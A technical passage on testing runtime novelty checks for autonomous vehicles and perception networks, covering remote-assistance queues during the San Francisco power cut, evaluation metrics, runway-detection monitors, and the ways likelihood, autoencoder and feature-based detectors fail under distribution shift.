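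Companies don't publish the real request rates. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of seven companies told Senator Edward Markey how often remote assistants intervene. So take an invented rate of one request per car every two hours. At any moment each car then needs an agent with probability $p = 30/7200 \approx 0.0042$, and $N = 3{,}000$ cars occupy 12.5 agents on average. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two cars in whether they need help, the variance of the number of busy agents, assuming there are always enough, is

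$$Np(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big].$$

For independent cars the standard deviation is 3.5, so 23 agents cover three standard deviations above the average. A correlation of 0.01 raises the number of agents needed to 71. Even this understates the problem, because correlated requests don't follow a bell curve. Most hours are quiet, but occasionally hundreds of cars send requests at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

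The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, described earlier, made many cars send the same kind of request at once. Waymo explained afterwards that it had introduced these confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a January filing with California's utilities regulator. Traffic signals were dark from as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and agents answered more slowly, so some cars stood at junctions until they got a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

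Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on autonomously. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total doesn't measure the effect of confirmation requests alone.

The waiting also affected emergency services, according to the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the company's hotline, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because cars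 that had already stopped were still in the way. The agency acknowledges that its records weren't designed to separate the cars' effects from those of the outage.

A simple model explains how such a backlog persists. Suppose $M$ cars each drive for $d$ seconds between dark junctions and then need an agent for $h$ seconds. If nobody waits, each car occupies an agent for a share $h/(d+h)$ of the time, so the fleet needs at least

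$$c = \frac{Mh}{d+h}$$

agents. With 500 cars, 60 seconds between junctions and 30 seconds per answer, that is 167. If only 70 are available, they can answer each car once every $Mh/c = 214$ seconds. Subtracting the 90 seconds of driving and being served leaves a wait of about 124 seconds at every junction. If harder scenes double the answering time, the wait rises to 309 seconds. These inputs are invented, and the model leaves out requests from the rest of the fleet.

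The queue of requests can also grow because waiting cars block others. Smith noticed images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and suggested that poor sorting and assignment of requests could cause delays beyond those caused by a staff shortage. In a jam, answering the cars behind might not help until an agent has answered the car at the front. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

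Hiring enough remote assistants for the worst hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the year. It costs less to answer a common question once for all the affected cars. Waymo sends its cars information about regional outages and now has alerts for sudden surges in requests about dead signals. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that cars in a blacked-out region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The number of questions then no longer grows with the number of cars. However, a wrong instruction would affect every car in the region at once, so regional instructions should expire after a set time, and each car should still check for cross traffic and for a police officer directing vehicles at the junction.

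## Testing the check before relying on it

A cautious fallback is practical for a fleet only if false alarms are rare, and it helps only if genuine alarms come in time. Engineers have to measure both the false alarm rate and the timing of genuine alarms before release. Most published evaluations instead measure how well a score separates two collections of images.

### Five tests

Engineers should fix the novelty score, the thresholds and the dwell times before they start, since adjusting them to the test results would make those results look too good. Hodge and colleagues assign the verification of a learned model to independent testers, and it makes sense for the same people to choose the contexts for testing the check. The tests are:

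1. Leave a whole context out of the training data and treat it as novel.
2. Change one condition slowly from covered to uncovered.
3. Replay recorded journeys through the check.
4. Add scenes that the data cover but that rarely occur.
5. Run the same simulated scenarios with and without the check.

The first test can use the invented context table from earlier, where the cell for wet nights in the city has 30 training journeys and 8 test journeys. Engineers remove all 38 from the training and calibration data, retrain the distance estimator and the novelty score, and run the new check on them. This shows how often the check detects a real context that was left out of training, with real spray and reflections. It also shows whether the estimator fails there, since the true distances are known. Repeating the test for every other cell will probably reveal some contexts that the check can't detect,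 which an average over cells would hide. But the retrained network is not the one that will go into the car, and engineers can leave out only contexts that somebody has recorded.

The test context has to be left out completely, including from any tuning of the detector, so engineers who train a detector on fog should test it on a different novel condition. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear score to a classifier's features, using images from some novel collections. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the score's AUROC was 94.5% on other images from a collection used for the fitting, but 74.7% on a collection that was not used. A score fitted to no novel images reached 80.8%, so the fitting had made the detector worse at recognising new kinds of novelty. On ImageNet, the AUROC fell from 98.9% for a collection used in the fitting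 to 91.7% for one that was not. The score had partly learned to recognise particular collections. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not inflate the results in this way, so tuning one number is much safer than training a detector on examples of novelty.

The slow ramp shows how far a condition has moved by the time the alarm comes. Engineers can compare that with the point where the learned component's error becomes intolerable. If the alarm comes at a rain setting of 26 and the error passes half a metre at 35, the alarm leaves some margin. If the error passes half a metre at 23, the same alarm is late, even if the delay in seconds looks short. Lowering the rain again tests the return dwell time. Cai and Koutsoukos's ramps could never exceed a rain setting of 60, so they don't show what happens in a sudden downpour at 100.

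Replayed journeys are the best source for the false-alarm rate because they keep the frames in order, so flags cluster as they would on the road. Engineers should replay them at full speed on the vehicle's own computer, which also reveals skipped frames. These journeys must be separate from those used to set the threshold. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which tests warnings for a model that controls a robot, reuses its calibration run for one table and so calls the result a calibration check, not an estimate of false alarms.

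However, a recording doesn't change in response to what the machine does. If the car had braked at an alarm, every later image would have been different. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for learned controllers, therefore alters stored recordings only to imitate sensor faults. It runs the simulation live for faults in the actions or the physics, because those faults change which situations the machine gets into.

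Engineers need to oversample rare scenes that training covered, such as tunnels or low sun, because a random set of journeys may contain only a few minutes of them. They then weight the results by how common each scene is. If a check raises 40 false alarms an hour in tunnels and 0.1 elsewhere, and tunnels make up 1% of driving, the overall rate is $0.01 \times 40 + 0.99 \times 0.1 \approx 0.5$ an hour. About four fifths of those alarms come from tunnels, where stopping is particularly undesirable.

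### Artificial fog and unrelated photographs

Engineers who have no recordings of fog can add fog to clear images with software. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested how well this works for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They measured each network's accuracy on real bad-weather images and on clear images with 15 artificial corruptions, then correlated the two across networks:

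| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues found that artificial frost predicted networks' accuracy in real fog better than artificial fog did. They conclude that artificial corruptions are a reasonable proxy on average, but someone testing a fog alarm needs the result for fog specifically. Their study measured accuracy rather than novelty scores, so it is only indirect evidence about novelty checks. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and drivers slow down and switch on their lights. A simple fog filter reproduces none of these effects, which is another reason to doubt that it is a good substitute for real fog.

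*ODP-Bench* (2025) found a similar gap for methods that try to predict a model's accuracy in new conditions. Across 29 test sets and 1,444 trained models, the methods worked on some shifts, such as artificial corruptions, but not on all complex real ones.

Unrelated image collections make an even weaker test. If the familiar images come from a car's camera and the novel ones are photographs of house numbers, a score can separate them by resolution, compression or colour balance. The test is quick, and a check that fails it isn't worth testing further, but passing it is almost no evidence of how the check would perform on an unfamiliar motorway.

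### What to measure

For a check in operation, the first three quantities to report are these:

- False alarms per hour in covered contexts. This counts alarms, after the dwell time, and not flags.
- Missed episodes, the share of entries into an uncovered context that produce no alarm. An alarm too late for the fallback to work should count as a miss.
- Detection delay, including its longest values as well as its average.

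None of these says whether the machine became safer. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three further measures for that. Let $S$ be a safety score for how a scenario turns out and $M$ a score for how much of its task the machine completes. The subscripts say whether the machine ran with the check, without it, or with perfect perception:

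$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}],$$
$$\text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{with}}],$$
$$\text{availability cost} = \mathbb{E}[M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with}}].$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that perception errors caused before the check was installed. Engineers usually estimate both for a whole vehicle in simulation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how they can run the same scenarios with and without the check.

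Guerin and colleagues did this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and image noise. Their monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They scored it in two ways:

| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
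| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An error of the pedestrian detector in a frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with little downside. But it only halved the number of collisions, from 8 to 4, and it reduced the car's driving time by 80%. With so few collisions, the true share it prevents could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Driving time fell so much partly because each alarm ended the run, so one early false alarm eliminated all the remaining frames. A car that returned to normal driving after an alarm would lose less time. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so the test overstates the safety gain.

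Safety gain can be negative. In Guerin and colleagues' drone example, if the check rejects a good landing zone, there may be no other safe one, and the drone then parachutes down wherever it is.

### Why a high AUROC may not give a usable threshold

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no vehicle could use. Consider two invented scores:

- With score A, 95% of novel readings score above every familiar reading, and the other 5% score below every familiar reading.
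- With score B, 5% of familiar readings score above every novel reading, and the other 95% score below every novel reading.

Checks A and B both have an AUROC of 95%. At a threshold that flags 1% of familiar readings, A catches 95% of the novel ones and B catches none. For B to catch any, its threshold would have to be loose enough to produce 3,600 false flags an hour in the braking car. The familiar readings with the highest scores might all come from tunnels, in which case a longer dwell time wouldn't help much either.

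Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is 100% even if every familiar reading scores 0.500 and every novel one 0.501, and a slight change in the camera could then push familiar readings over the threshold. The paper proposes a measure that penalises poor separation. Engineers can also test the effect of a camera change directly by replaying covered journeys recorded with a different camera of the same model.

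Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, converted AUROC into hourly rates of false flags for fixed surveillance cameras. The detectors compared each frame with normal frames from the same scene, and their AUROC averaged 70%. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unusual frames, the median was 26,406 false flags an hour at ten frames a second, or 73% of all normal frames. On footage from a different scene, the AUROC fell to 50%. This drop matters less for a novelty check, because the test counted ordinary frames from an unfamiliar scene as normal, whereas a novelty check should flag them.

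### Finding runways from the air

In their runway study, Dario and colleagues put three kinds of monitor through the same test. The written ODD required clear daylight and a single, fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees of its centreline, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Only 64% of the training images met the position and attitude limits.

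Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector on those images and put three monitors around it, in this order:

1. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the written limits. It has no weather data, so it can't enforce the rule about clear daylight.
2. The image monitor sets limits on the four image statistics described earlier, such as brightness and the amount of edges.
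3. The model monitor is a box monitor on the network's last layer, built from correct detections.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as hazardous if the detector missed the runway or drew a wrong box. A box was correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, 20.2% of the images were hazardous. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and gives the share of errors among the images that the monitors let through.

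| Monitors | Hazardous and rejected (safety gain) | Hazardous and accepted (residual hazard) | Correct but rejected (availability cost) | Errors among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
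| ODD and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image and model | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the hazardous images that got through from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images. Dario and colleagues stress that this gain is nearly the sum of the monitors' separate gains, so the monitors catch different errors. But they rejected 40.8% of all images, 9.7% correctly and 31.1% wrongly. Rejecting that many images at random would have cut the hazardous images by 8.2 percentage points, compared with the monitors' 9.7. Of the images that passed all three monitors, 17.7% were still hazardous.

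This is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, whose job is to enforce the limits whether or not the network copes beyond them. The image monitor, too, looks for unusual images and not for errors. Its strengths should show when the images really are unusual, so Dario and colleagues applied five artificial corruptions at three strengths to every test image. Fog and frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, gave opposite results for the image monitor:

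| Condition | Images with errors | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Correct but rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No corruption | 20.2% | 19.1% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 37% | 31.1% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 76% | 58.7% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 96% | 66.6% |
| Light frosted blur | 27.2% | 19.6% | 19% | 14.4% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 16% | 13.4% |
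| Heavy frosted blur | 40.7% | 71.7% | 70% | 43.3% |

Fog did fairly little harm to the runway detector, yet in heavy fog the monitor rejected almost every image. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected about as many images as it did without any blur. Frosted blur presumably leaves brightness, saturation and the amount of edges roughly unchanged. With medium defocus blur, the monitor rejected every image. Someone who tested only one kind of blur could have concluded either that the monitor detects blur perfectly or that it doesn't detect it at all.

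The model monitor was no substitute. It caught only 16% of the errors in medium frosted blur and 27% in heavy fog.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable in fog because such conditions are relatively rare. Overall, however, they judge the availability that the monitors leave "insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems" and call the loss of availability a major open challenge for all three kinds of monitor. The monitors evaluated each image separately, so a dwell time might remove many of the false rejections during a real approach. The number depends on whether the rejected images are scattered across approaches or come from the same few, which the test doesn't show.

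### No misses in 92 runs

A detector that misses nothing in a small test may still miss a fair number of cases in use. Cai and Koutsoukos's detectors missed none of the 92 simulated runs in which rain exceeded the training range. If the runs are independent, the earlier formula for failure-free test journeys gives an upper bound on the miss rate of $1 - 0.05^{1/92} \approx 3.2\%$ with 95% confidence. A single miss would have raised the bound to about 5%.

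The false-alarm result is weaker because the 108 covered runs add up to only 0.21 hours of driving. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, then after $T$ hours without one, the rate is below about $3/T$ per hour with 95% confidence. For these runs, the bound is about 14 false alarms an hour. Lowering it to one false alarm per 100 hours would take 300 hours of covered driving without a false alarm.

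Delays need a similar calculation. Suppose engineers want a time within which at least 95% of detections will occur. The longest of $n$ independent delays is at least that long with probability $1 - 0.95^n$, which passes 95% at $n = 59$. They can therefore run 59 episodes and use the longest delay in the braking calculation. Cai and Koutsoukos report only averages, although their 92 runs would have been enough.

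All these bounds apply only to the mixture of episodes in the test, which here means rain that increases at particular rates in one simulator. A thousand more rain episodes wouldn't show how well the check detects fog. Engineers could try to treat the kinds of novelty as a sample, but detecting five kinds out of five would only show that the check misses fewer than 45% of kinds. Even that result would hold only if someone had drawn the five at random from everything the car might meet, and nobody has a list of those things to draw from.

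### Benchmarks for driving and robotics

Recent benchmarks come closer to these needs than collections of small photographs, though none covers them all. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) use 12 real and synthetic data sets in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. The familiar images are ordinary German street scenes, and the novel ones include similar scenes with unexpected obstacles and the same scenes with added fog. General pretrained encoders combined with a model of how their features are distributed did better than existing detectors. Keser and colleagues also show that discarding the flagged images improves the results of a network that labels street scenes, which is more informative than AUROC alone. But the benchmark scores single images, so it doesn't measure false alarms per hour or delays.

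Another group of benchmarks tests whether detectors can find strange objects on the road. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) notes that earlier benchmarks mostly show clear weather, and reports that a leading method performs much worse in bad weather. Its dataset, ComsAmy, adds rain and darkness. But ComsAmy has only 468 images, according to *ClimaOoD* (2025), which leaves few for each combination of weather and obstacle.

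OOD-RL-Bench does measure detection delay. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors against nine kinds of disturbance in a simulated moon lander. Novelty scores can drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, so they compared each disturbed run with scores from undisturbed runs at the same time steps. Several detectors detected corrupted sensor readings and sudden changes of regime. Delayed readings and changes in how the lander responds to its controls were difficult to detect. The lander is a small simulated system, so the results may not carry over to cameras.

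Run length can also distort a robot benchmark. In many tests, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until the time limit. An alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps will then catch mostly failures. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared such a clock-based alarm with FIPER, the method of *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which raises an alarm only when both the robot's observations and its planned actions look abnormal. On a task called PushT, the clock scored 97% and FIPER 71% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Among PushT runs still going at fixed points in time, which a clock cannot tell apart, FIPER did no better than chance. On two other tasks, it did better than chance among runs still going at a quarter of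 the time limit. The clock never significantly beat FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms.

To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new runs with a different robot controller and changed only the rule for ending them. The clock's balanced accuracy rose from 50% to 96.5%. They recommend calibrating and scoring a clock in the same way as any detector said to give early warning. Cai and Koutsoukos's rain test would probably pass this check, because the rain followed the same kind of schedule in covered and uncovered runs. A clock set to catch all 92 storms would have raised false alarms in most of the 108 covered runs.

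## How the check fails when the distribution shifts

Several things can cause a miss like the one Dario and colleagues' image monitor made in medium frosted blur. Some leave signs in the logs, but others produce scores that look normal until engineers compare them with a second measurement.

### Foreign images that look more familiar than the training data

A generative model estimates how probable an image is, so an obvious novelty score is the negative log-likelihood. It ought to be high for unfamiliar images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that it can be lower than for the training data. They trained Glow, a model whose likelihoods engineers can compute exactly, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and a second copy on pictures of clothing. The scores below are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2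 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values:

| Training images | Test images | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | New photographs from the same collection | 3.464 |
| Photographs | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | New pictures of clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Images of a single colour scored lowest, at 0.589 bits per value. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference.

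According to Nalisnick and colleagues, this happens because the two collections have roughly the same average image, but the house numbers vary less around it. In the first colour channel, the variance summed over all pixels was 49.6 for the house numbers and 61.9 for the photographs. The model's log-likelihood peaks near the average image, so images close to it score as more likely. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both collections. Fog does something similar to a camera image, so a likelihood score may well rise as the fog thickens.

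*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports that normalizing flows, the family of models that includes Glow, learn relationships between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images. A smooth image from outside the training distribution is therefore easy for them to predict.

### Why the most likely image can be atypical

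A simple example shows that a high likelihood need not mean a typical image. Suppose an image consists of $d = 3{,}072$ independent numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, with 0 meaning mid-grey. Its log-density is

$$\ln p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi - \frac{r^2}{2}, \qquad r^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 .$$

The density is highest at $r = 0$, which is a uniform grey image. But $r^2$ is a sum of 3,072 terms with mean 1 and variance 2, so it averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 78. Practically every sampled image therefore lies about 55 units from the grey one. The grey image has a density $e^{1536}$ times higher than these, but sampling would never produce it because there is so little volume near $r = 0$. The volume available at distance $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$, where $d = 3{,}072$, and the product $r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2}$ peaks at $r = \sqrt{d-1} \approx 55.4$.

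*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether the likelihood is close to its usual value, instead of whether it is high. In the example, a check could flag any image whose $r^2$ differs from 3,072 by more than three standard deviations, or about 235. This catches the grey image but misses an image that is grey except for one pixel with the absurd value of 55.4, because that image's $r^2$ is also about 3,072.

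Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that typicality is the wrong explanation, because it implies that house numbers belong to the distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, in a part that nobody ever samples. They find it more plausible that the models are slightly wrong. In their example, a model should spread its probability evenly over a million covered images. If it wrongly gives 1% of the total to 10,000 foreign images, each foreign image gets a probability of $10^{-6}$, while each covered image gets only $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. The model then ranks every foreign image above every covered one, yet its average log-likelihood on covered images drops by only about 0.01, from $-13.816$ to $-13.826$. With 100 foreign images, the drop could be as small as 0.0001. An engineer watching the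 training curve would not notice drops this small.

Under either explanation, the remedy is to treat unusually low novelty scores as suspicious too. In a one-sided conformal check, this failure produces p-values that stay near 1, whereas p-values from covered driving are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Engineers can flag both extremes, for instance p-values below 0.5% and above 99.5%, which keeps the false-flag rate at about 1%. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) also suggests comparing the deep model's results with those of a plain multivariate normal distribution. A large disagreement is a reason to distrust the deep model.

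### Autoencoders that rebuild what they never saw

An autoencoder may learn a rule for compressing images that works just as well outside the training data. A simple example is a linear autoencoder that compresses two numbers into one. If its training points lie near the line where the two numbers are equal, between $(3,3)$ and $(7,7)$, it learns to replace each point with the nearest point on that line. It rebuilds $(7,3)$ as $(5,5)$, with a squared error of 8. But it rebuilds $(70,70)$ perfectly, even though that point is far from all the training points.

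The VAE's poor result in Kaur and colleagues' fog test may have a similar cause. The latent variables may still reveal the shift when the reconstruction error is low. In the linear example, the latent value for $(70,70)$ is ten times the largest in training, so a limit on the latent value would catch it. In the logs, this failure appears as a low reconstruction error with latent values outside their usual range. If the latent values are also normal, detecting the shift requires a different score or sensor.

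*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) asks why engineers who don't trust a neural network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs should trust another network's estimate of how likely those inputs are.

### New objects with old features

A feature-based score can't detect new objects if the network gives them the same features as familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to 95% accuracy on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

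Retraining the classifier with more pictures of cats wouldn't help much, since it could still ignore whatever distinguishes them from dogs. More varied training data and a larger network do help, but slowly. Li and colleagues estimated the unavoidable error by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and novel images. Even with features from a very large pretrained encoder, the oracle's AUROC fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a difficult collection of unfamiliar objects. (A non-linear classifier might do better, so this is an estimate rather than a strict limit.)

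Engineers can use the same test on a context they have left out of training. If a supervised classifier can't separate that context's features from those of covered contexts, they need another encoder or another sensor. If the classifier can separate them but the novelty score can't, the features contain the necessary information and the score doesn't use it.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test spoiled because the supposedly novel class, memos, was in the training data. The detector, meant to flag unfamiliar scanned documents, correctly scored memos as familiar, so its AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, the AUROC was 91.1%. But across 19 settings without this mistake, a supervised classifier reached 87 to 100%, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it.

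Feature collapse does not appear in the novelty log during operation. It becomes apparent only when another measurement conflicts with the network's output, for example when the radar measures the distance to an oversized lorry as 40 metres and the camera network estimates it as 20.

### Familiar contexts that look new

Irrelevant detail can cause false alarms and hide real novelty at the same time. Suppose a check adds up the squares of 384 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in covered driving. The sum averages 384, with a standard deviation of about 28. Now consider two changes:

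- In heavy rain, the one feature that matters for the distance estimate shifts by 5 standard deviations. This adds 25 to the average score.
- On a street full of billboards, the variance of 100 irrelevant features rises by half. This adds 50.

At a 1% threshold, the check flags about 8% of the rainy images and 29% of the harmless images with billboards. A check that used only the relevant feature would detect the rain almost every time and ignore the billboards.

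Choosing the relevant features in advance is difficult. When Li and colleagues used the novel images themselves to choose the most informative directions, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen to detect one collection of images worsened detection of others.

Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty have a similar weakness. Some familiar photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier's uncertainty is appropriately high. Li and colleagues found that such photographs were hard to tell from novel ones, with an AUROC of only about 60%. A street scene with a cyclist pushing a pram might be mistaken for a novel one for the same reason.

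In the logs, false alarms of this kind recur at the same places or with the same objects, while the component's error stays normal. The relevance weighting that Cai and colleagues use can reduce them, but the weights come from the network being checked. If that network wrongly gives no weight to something important, the weighted score will leave it out too. Adding the harmless scenes to the calibration set also reduces the alarms, but it raises the threshold everywhere. Guérin and colleagues would judge either remedy by how many wrong predictions the check still detects, which is the right test here.

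### Familiar frames in an unfamiliar order

A score computed separately for each frame is the same whether the frames of a drive are played forwards, backwards or in random order. If the camera gets stuck on an image with a p-value of 0.4, the cumulative sum described earlier never rises, because $-\ln 0.4 - 2$ is negative, so the check would pass the frozen image indefinitely.

A frozen camera image is easy to spot in the logs because the score stays constant, while real camera noise makes it jitter from frame to frame. A skid is harder to find because the scores vary normally. Engineers can see the problem only by comparing the motion in the images with the steering angle and wheel speeds.

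A simple physics calculation can test the braking car's distance estimates with little computing. At 97 km/h the car moves about 27 metres a second, so its estimated distance from a stopped obstacle should fall by that much each second. If the estimate hasn't changed, the camera or the network has failed. The network's average error, 0.56 metres, is much smaller than the expected change. For a moving obstacle, the car would also need the obstacle's speed, perhaps from radar. CODiT doesn't need a formula like this, but it takes much more computing.

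### Concept shift

In a concept shift, such as the one that worn brake pads cause, the inputs have the same distribution as in training. It follows that for any score $A$ and any threshold $h$,

$$P_{\text{operation}}\big(A(x) > h\big) = P_{\text{training}}\big(A(x) > h\big).$$

The check flags exactly as many readings as before, and its AUROC is 50%.

The remedy is to measure the outcome. If the car's model predicts a deceleration of 7 m/s² and the car achieves only 5 m/s², a stop from 97 km/h takes about 20 metres more than planned. With a measurement noise of 0.5 m/s² per stop, a single stop is enough to reveal a loss of 2 m/s². Early wear might cause a loss of only 0.2 m/s², which is too small to detect in one stop but amounts to four standard errors in an average over 100 independent stops. In the logs, the p-values stay evenly spread while the prediction errors drift in one direction.

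The car can check the camera network's distance estimates after it stops. A parking sensor measures the remaining gap, and adding the distance travelled since each image gives the true distance when the image was taken, provided the obstacle stood still. The comparison would come too late for that stop, but a fleet could collect thousands of them a day.

A concept shift can eventually cause a normal alarm. If wrong predictions bring the car much closer to an obstacle than it ever came in training, the images will look unfamiliar, but by then the car may be too close to brake in time.

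### Slow drift and recalibration

If the surroundings change slowly, engineers may want to recalibrate the check regularly so that it doesn't keep raising alarms. But the recalibrated check may accept conditions in which the component no longer works.

In an invented example, haze builds up on a camera lens and raises the average novelty score by 0.01 standard deviations a day. One check compares new scores with those from the original calibration set, and another with those from the last 30 days. Both have a target false-flag rate of 1%, and the scores are normally distributed.

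| Day | Rise in average score | Average distance error | Readings flagged, fixed reference | Readings flagged, moving reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.56 m | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.78 m | 9% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 2 | 1.00 m | 37% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.22 m | 75% | 1.5% |

On day 200 the average error is 1 metre, which is the whole margin of a car that stops 1 metre short. By then the change has been visible against the fixed reference for months. The moving reference is always about 15 days behind, a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations, so its figure stays at 1.5% however bad the lens gets.

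A check with a moving reference detects a sudden change only briefly. Suppose the score rises by three standard deviations overnight. At first the check flags 75% of readings. Once readings from the new context make up a share $s$ of the reference, they fill almost all of its top 1%, so the check can flag only about $0.01/s$ of them. This limit is 30% after one day, 10% after three days and 2% after fifteen.

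A check against a fixed reference keeps flagging harmless changes, such as a new camera model. Engineers can run fixed and moving references together, using the fixed one to detect accumulated change and the moving one to detect sudden change. They should recalibrate the fixed one only after test drives with known distances have shown that the component's error is still acceptable. They should also log the threshold, because with a moving reference, a threshold that rises for months may be the only visible sign of drift.

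### Faults that disable the component and its check together

A camera fault can cause errors in the distance estimator and the novelty check at once, because both use the same images. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings and software faults among the causes of covariate shift. One of their examples is a module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. On a freezing day, the sensor outputs 32 and the module processes it as 32°C, so a rule that excludes icy roads would accept the reading.

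Shared causes matter so much because engineers often multiply failure probabilities as if they were independent. If the component fails on one trip in 1,000 and the check independently misses one failure in 100, a failure goes undetected on one trip in 100,000. If a shared fault also disables both on one trip in 10,000, undetected failures become about 11 times as common. Almost all of them come from the shared fault, so improving the novelty score would hardly change the total.

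The check should take at least some of its evidence from a separate sensor, with separate power and software where possible. Even separate sensors can fail together, as when two cameras face the same low sun. The system should also treat a missing or outdated score as an alarm, because a check that has crashed can't raise one. Signs of these failures in the logs include identical timestamps, gaps, and scores that freeze at the same time as the component's output.

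### Inputs crafted to mislead both

Someone who can alter the input may be able to make the component err while keeping the novelty score normal. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to such inputs. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) reports that a detector is highly unlikely to withstand small, deliberate changes to the pixels unless its training included such changes.

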